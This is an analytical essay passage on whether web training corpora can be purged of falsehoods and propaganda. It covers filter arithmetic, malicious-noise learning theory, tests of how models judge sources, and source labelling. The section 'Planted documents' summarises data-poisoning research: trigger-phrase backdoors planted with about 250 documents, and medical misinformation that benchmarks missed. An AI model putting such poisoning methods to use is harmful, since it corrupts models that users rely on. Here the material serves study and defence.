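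Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones by the internal activity of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The classifiers detected most of the false facts that contradicted science or history. They failed on all of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five false claims about earlier events.

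The reply is therefore strongest for falsehoods that contradict a large body of other text. A false law of gravity conflicts with thousands of pages about planets, tides and satellites. An invented death toll for one village or a false account of who fired first conflicts with almost nothing, and governments have more reason to lie about such matters than about gravity.

The experiment may also overstate how easily a model absorbs plausible falsehoods, because the false documents came at the end of training and concentrated on a single claim. On the other hand, each false fact had to compete with everything the model had already learned. Propaganda usually comes with supporting material, including false histories, invented witnesses and reports that cite each other. If one government controls the press in a language, much of the other text about a war in that language may support the false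 account. If no independent reporter reached the village, or if the reporters who reached it work for newspapers that block crawlers, the corpus may contain nothing that contradicts that account.

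## Could any procedure clean a corpus completely?

If a model can't reliably pick out the true account from contradictory text, a developer might try to remove every false account before training. A sceptic can argue that no procedure can remove every falsehood from a large web corpus and also keep the true statements a model needs. The claim includes keeping true statements because deleting the whole corpus would remove every error in it. The sceptic's argument has several steps, some much stronger than others.

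### Truth and text

A filter that uses only a document's text can't always separate true reports from false ones, because the two can be worded identically. Suppose a short news report says that a bridge is intact. A reporter who has just crossed the bridge might write this, but so might an official who knows that an air raid destroyed it yesterday. The filter must treat identical reports alike, so it will either keep the false one or delete the true one. A better classifier wouldn't help unless it had information from outside the text.

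A checker that can consult other reports, satellite photographs or court records avoids this problem wherever a good record exists. But *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes having experts screen all training text as impractical and prohibitively expensive, so software would do most of the checking.

A language model used to check a corpus can be more accurate than the average source it learned from. The sceptic objects that it learned from similar text, so it will tend to share the errors that are widespread there, as would a model that rewrites a corpus. But historians also learn mostly from flawed documents, and they still expose forgeries by comparing sources, spotting anachronisms and asking who had a reason to lie. They have also left many questions open because the surviving documents don't settle them, and a model with the same documents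 would be no better off.

### Disputed and changing facts

Some statements have no agreed label. Two honest curators with the same evidence may disagree about who owns an island or whether an armed group are terrorists, and more evidence may not settle the disagreement. This affects only part of a corpus, since nobody disputes facts like the boiling point of water. A curator can also avoid ruling on a claim by keeping the name of whoever made it, because "The government claims the island" is true whoever owns the island.

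Facts also change. A page that names the prime minister may become false after an election, and journals retract papers years after publishing them. A corpus free of errors in January would contain some by February. Dating statements solves much of this problem, because a statement about who was prime minister in March 2023 stays true. But many web pages have no reliable date, and a page that relies on a retracted paper may never mention the retraction.

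### What deletion can't repair

Even a filter that never makes a mistake can't restore what is missing from the pool, such as a massacre that no document reports. Someone would have to find or write new text to fill the gap, and that may be impossible if the event left no witnesses or records.

Deleting a falsehood can also delete its refutation. A fact-check has to state the claim it refutes, so a filter that searches for the claim's wording will find both the original and the correction. If the filter removes both, the model never learns that the claim is false, and it may have no good answer when a user brings the claim up. A filter that can distinguish a claim from its refutation could keep the correction, so this objection applies only to crude filters.

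### A filter that is right 95% of the time

Even a good filter makes many mistakes when it runs on a whole corpus. If 1% of a billion documents are false, a filter that correctly identifies 95% of both the false and the sound documents would miss 500,000 false ones and wrongly flag 49.5 million sound ones.

| | False documents | Sound documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 10 million | 990 million |
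| Removed | 9.5 million | 49.5 million |
| Left | 0.5 million | 940.5 million |

The filter leaves half a million false documents, and 84% of the documents it removes are sound. Sound documents outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. If $e$ is the share of documents that are false and $a$ is the filter's accuracy, the share of removed documents that are sound is

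$$\frac{(1-e)(1-a)}{(1-e)(1-a) + e\,a}$$

With 1% of documents false, the filter would need to be 99% accurate just to bring this share down to half.

The same filter looks much better by other measures. It cuts the proportion of false documents from 1% to about 0.05% and loses only 5% of the sound ones. Many developers would accept that result, although the loss would be serious if the 5% included most of the survivors' accounts of a war.

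A developer could also run several filters in turn. If their mistakes were independent, six filters would leave an average of 0.16 false documents in the whole corpus and keep 728 million sound ones, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out complete cleaning. But filters trained on similar text tend to miss the same falsehoods, especially coherent errors, which read like knowledge. If one false document in a hundred gets past every filter, 100,000 will remain however many filters the developer adds, and each extra filter will remove more sound text.

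### How much malicious text a learner can tolerate

Learning theory asks a more precise version of this question. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied programs that learn a rule from examples, such as which objects belong to a category. Each time the program asks for an example, there is a probability $\beta$ that an adversary supplies one instead. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the state of the program. For almost any kind of rule, Kearns and Li proved that no program can be sure of keeping its error rate below $\epsilon$ unless

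$$\beta < \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

To reach 90% accuracy, the adversary's share must therefore be below about 9%.

The proof describes two possible worlds that produce the same documents. Suppose there are 1,000 honest documents about a war, and 100 of them say which army burned a village. A propagandist adds 100 documents in the same style that blame the other army, so 100 documents now blame each side. The corpus would be exactly the same if the other army had burned the village and a propagandist had added the documents blaming the first. No method that uses only these documents can do better than guess which army burned the village. The propagandist wrote 100 of the 1,100 documents, or 9.1% (0.1/1.1).

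Random mistakes do much less harm. Programs can learn some kinds of rule even when nearly half the labels are wrong at random, because enough examples will outweigh the mistakes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes both results as well known, and treats the share of examples an adversary controls as essentially a lower limit on any learner's error.

Kearns and Li also showed that, for the finite families of rules they studied, a program can reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ if the adversary's share of the examples is below $\epsilon/4$. The program only has to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. With 1% malicious examples, no program can guarantee an error rate below about 1%, but this method can get close to 4%.

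Programs tolerate far less corrupted data when they are trained only on examples that belong to the category. For rules that require several of $n$ yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, the share of examples an adversary controls must be below $\epsilon/(n-1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate. With 101 conditions and a target of 90% accuracy, that limit is 0.1%. A pretraining corpus is somewhat similar, because it consists of things people wrote and has no systematic collection of statements labelled false. But a language model doesn't learn rules of this simple form, so the 0.1% figure doesn't apply to it.

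*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) considers a program that is given an endless list of strings from an unknown language, mixed with strings that don't belong to it. The program must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the language. The language can be any set of strings, including, in principle, the set of true sentences. The paper proves that this is possible for every countable collection of candidate languages if and only if the contaminated share of the list shrinks towards zero. A program can succeed despite infinitely many bad examples if they become rare enough, but a constant share can make the task impossible. Nothing suggests that the share of falsehood on the web is shrinking towards zero.

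### When most of the text is untrustworthy

On some subjects, honest accounts make up less than half of the available text. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest and the rest could be anything. If $\alpha$ is one half, the false data could be a copy of the honest data with every value shifted by the same amount, and nothing in the dataset would show which half was real.

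Charikar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of estimation problems, a program can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right, even when most of the data is false. False data that closely resembles the genuine data can move an answer only slightly, while false data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster. If a fifth of the data is genuine, the list might contain about five answers, one for each cluster that could be the genuine one.

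A small set of verified examples can then show which answer is right. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so a few checks could make a mostly false dataset usable. But the verified examples must come from the same source as the honest data, so checking football results would not reveal which account of a war to believe. Even choosing the best answer on the list may not give an accurate result. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the best answer on the lists that earlier methods produced could be quite inaccurate.

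These theorems concern a single well-defined target, whereas a language model learns about millions of subjects. Their reasoning still applies, because no procedure that uses only the text can distinguish two worlds that would produce the same text. The relevant figure is the share of malicious text on each subject. Propagandists might write 0.1% of a corpus but 70% of its documents about one war. The model could then be 99.9% accurate overall and wrong about everything that matters in that war. Charikar and colleagues' result suggests that experts should verify a few documents on each such subject, rather than spend time on subjects where the documents already agree.

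### Planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how little malicious text it takes to change a language model's behavior. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

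The trigger phrase was so unusual that no ordinary text competed with the planted documents. A claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France would compete with an enormous number of true ones about Paris, so the result doesn't mean that 250 documents could teach a model that claim. The result is more worrying for obscure subjects, on which there may be only a few hundred documents in total. Even then, the effect may fade with further training on clean text, as it slowly did in a related experiment where Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

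A filter that removed a random 95% of the 250 planted documents would leave about 12, far fewer than the 100 that had no effect. But documents planted for one purpose tend to resemble each other, so a real filter would probably catch nearly all or nearly none of them.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation, and models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. The models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who judged the corpus by test scores would not have noticed the damage.

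Alber and colleagues then checked the models' answers instead of the corpus. They compared each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though roughly a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. A developer who checks answers doesn't have to find every bad document, but can only catch errors about relationships in the database.

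### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An accidental error can also enter a model. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" names a laboratory technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s that a journal had printed in two columns. The software that digitised them read across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

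The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate mistake. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022. By April 2025, the phrase had appeared in 22 papers.

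Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

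These completions are good evidence that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in the models' training text, but weaker evidence that the models treat the technique as real. A model that has memorised a badly scanned page will reproduce the scanning error when completing it, as it would any other memorised text. A better test would be to ask the models what vegetative electron microscopy is, or to see whether they recommend it for an experiment.

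The case also shows why such errors are hard to remove. A filter that deleted every document containing the phrase would delete Snoswell and colleagues' article about it. An automated tool that checks 130 million scientific articles a week now searches for the phrase, but only because someone had already spotted it. A curator who relied on publishers' judgment would have received conflicting answers. Springer Nature found several problems with one paper that used the phrase and retracted it. Elsevier first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later corrected it.

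### Text that a machine can check

The sceptic's argument fails for some kinds of text. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a curator could build a collection with no invalid proofs. Krestnikov used an algebra program to generate and verify the problems in the experiments on contradictory solutions. The trained models showed no preference for the truth over most coherent errors, but a curator could have used the algebra program to find every wrong answer and clean the corpus completely with little effort.

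Most text is hard to check, even in mathematics and programming. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't confirm that the English sentence beside the proof means the same thing. Tests can show that a program does what its author intended in the cases tested, but a tax program can pass all its tests while using last year's rates. News, history and politics have no such checkers.

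### Whether a few errors matter

Developers may not need a perfectly clean corpus. Mohri and colleagues found that most of the text on several exam subjects is already right, so a model that always gave the more common answer on those subjects would not need its corpus cleaned. They still expect models trained on the raw crawl to learn inaccuracies in some rare cases.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on how they are spread across subjects. Suppose half a million false documents survive filtering. If each concerns a different subject that also has a thousand accurate documents, a model could ignore nearly all of them. If they concern a thousand subjects, with 500 false documents and 50 accurate ones on each, the model will probably learn a thousand falsehoods. A developer can't distinguish these cases by the overall error rate. Scattered mistakes are more like the first case,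 and organised propaganda is more like the second.

### Whether newer models judge sources better

A model that could recognise unreliable sources would make a better filter, and it would also need less protection from bad text. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well models recognised unreliable sources among documents in their prompts. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the styles of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. For example, a Britannica-style article might give an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story gives it as $9.5 billion. The researchers gave each document a web address and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

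In one task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document contradicted each other. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using claims from the unreliable document. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was Britannica.

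| Model | Fan fiction only | Contradictory sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The three models that reason before they answer (o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) nearly always chose the better source when two sources disagreed. But when the only answer came from a story, they usually repeated it. All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked, so the problem was that they didn't apply this distinction. Gemini's plan for one summary included a note that fan fiction was not a factual source, but Gemini then included a grant programme mentioned only in the story.

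The test used obvious differences in style, which real propaganda often lacks. In another test, Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini's error rate rose to 24%, although most of these errors were "I don't know" answers, which a cautious reader might also have given.

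Companies have since replaced these models, and tests from 2026 suggest that newer ones handle false stories well when good reporting is available to contradict them. Chatbots rarely agreed with Kremlin narratives in Greene and Shapiro's test, but the Global Disinformation Index found that they often repeated such claims on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. These tests used real subjects and different scoring, so their figures aren't comparable with those of the SMeL Test, but the pattern is similar. Models do much better when a reliable source contradicts the unreliable one than when the unreliable source stands alone.

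### Source labels instead of deletion

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models judge sources poorly partly because developers usually remove information about where pretraining documents came from, so models have to infer it from style. Several research teams have trained small models on documents labelled with their web domain or a unique identifier. Ahdritz and Kleiman think that larger models trained this way might become better at weighing sources.

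Labels also avoid several of the sceptic's objections. A curator only has to decide whether a ministry published a casualty figure, not whether the figure is true. A label can record a document's date or the fact that a journal has retracted it, and a refutation can stay in the corpus beside the claim it refutes.

Suppose that 1,000 ministry pages say 12 people died in an attack and 100 pages by local residents say that hundreds did. A model trained without labels learns the overall mixture,

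$$p(\text{claim}) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, p(\text{claim} \mid s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of pages from source $s$. It would give the ministry's figure a probability of about 91%. A model trained with labels can learn the two terms $p(\text{claim} \mid s)$ separately, and so learn that the ministry says 12 and the residents say hundreds.

But most users will ask only how many people died. The model must then follow one source or report both, and its developer influences which it does through post-training or a default label. The curator's judgement still affects the answer, but the developer can change a default much more easily than restore a deleted document.

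To label copied text correctly, a curator would also have to trace the wording back to its origin. Most of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues traced was outside known government and news sites, so a label with the site's web address would not show that a passage began as a government script.
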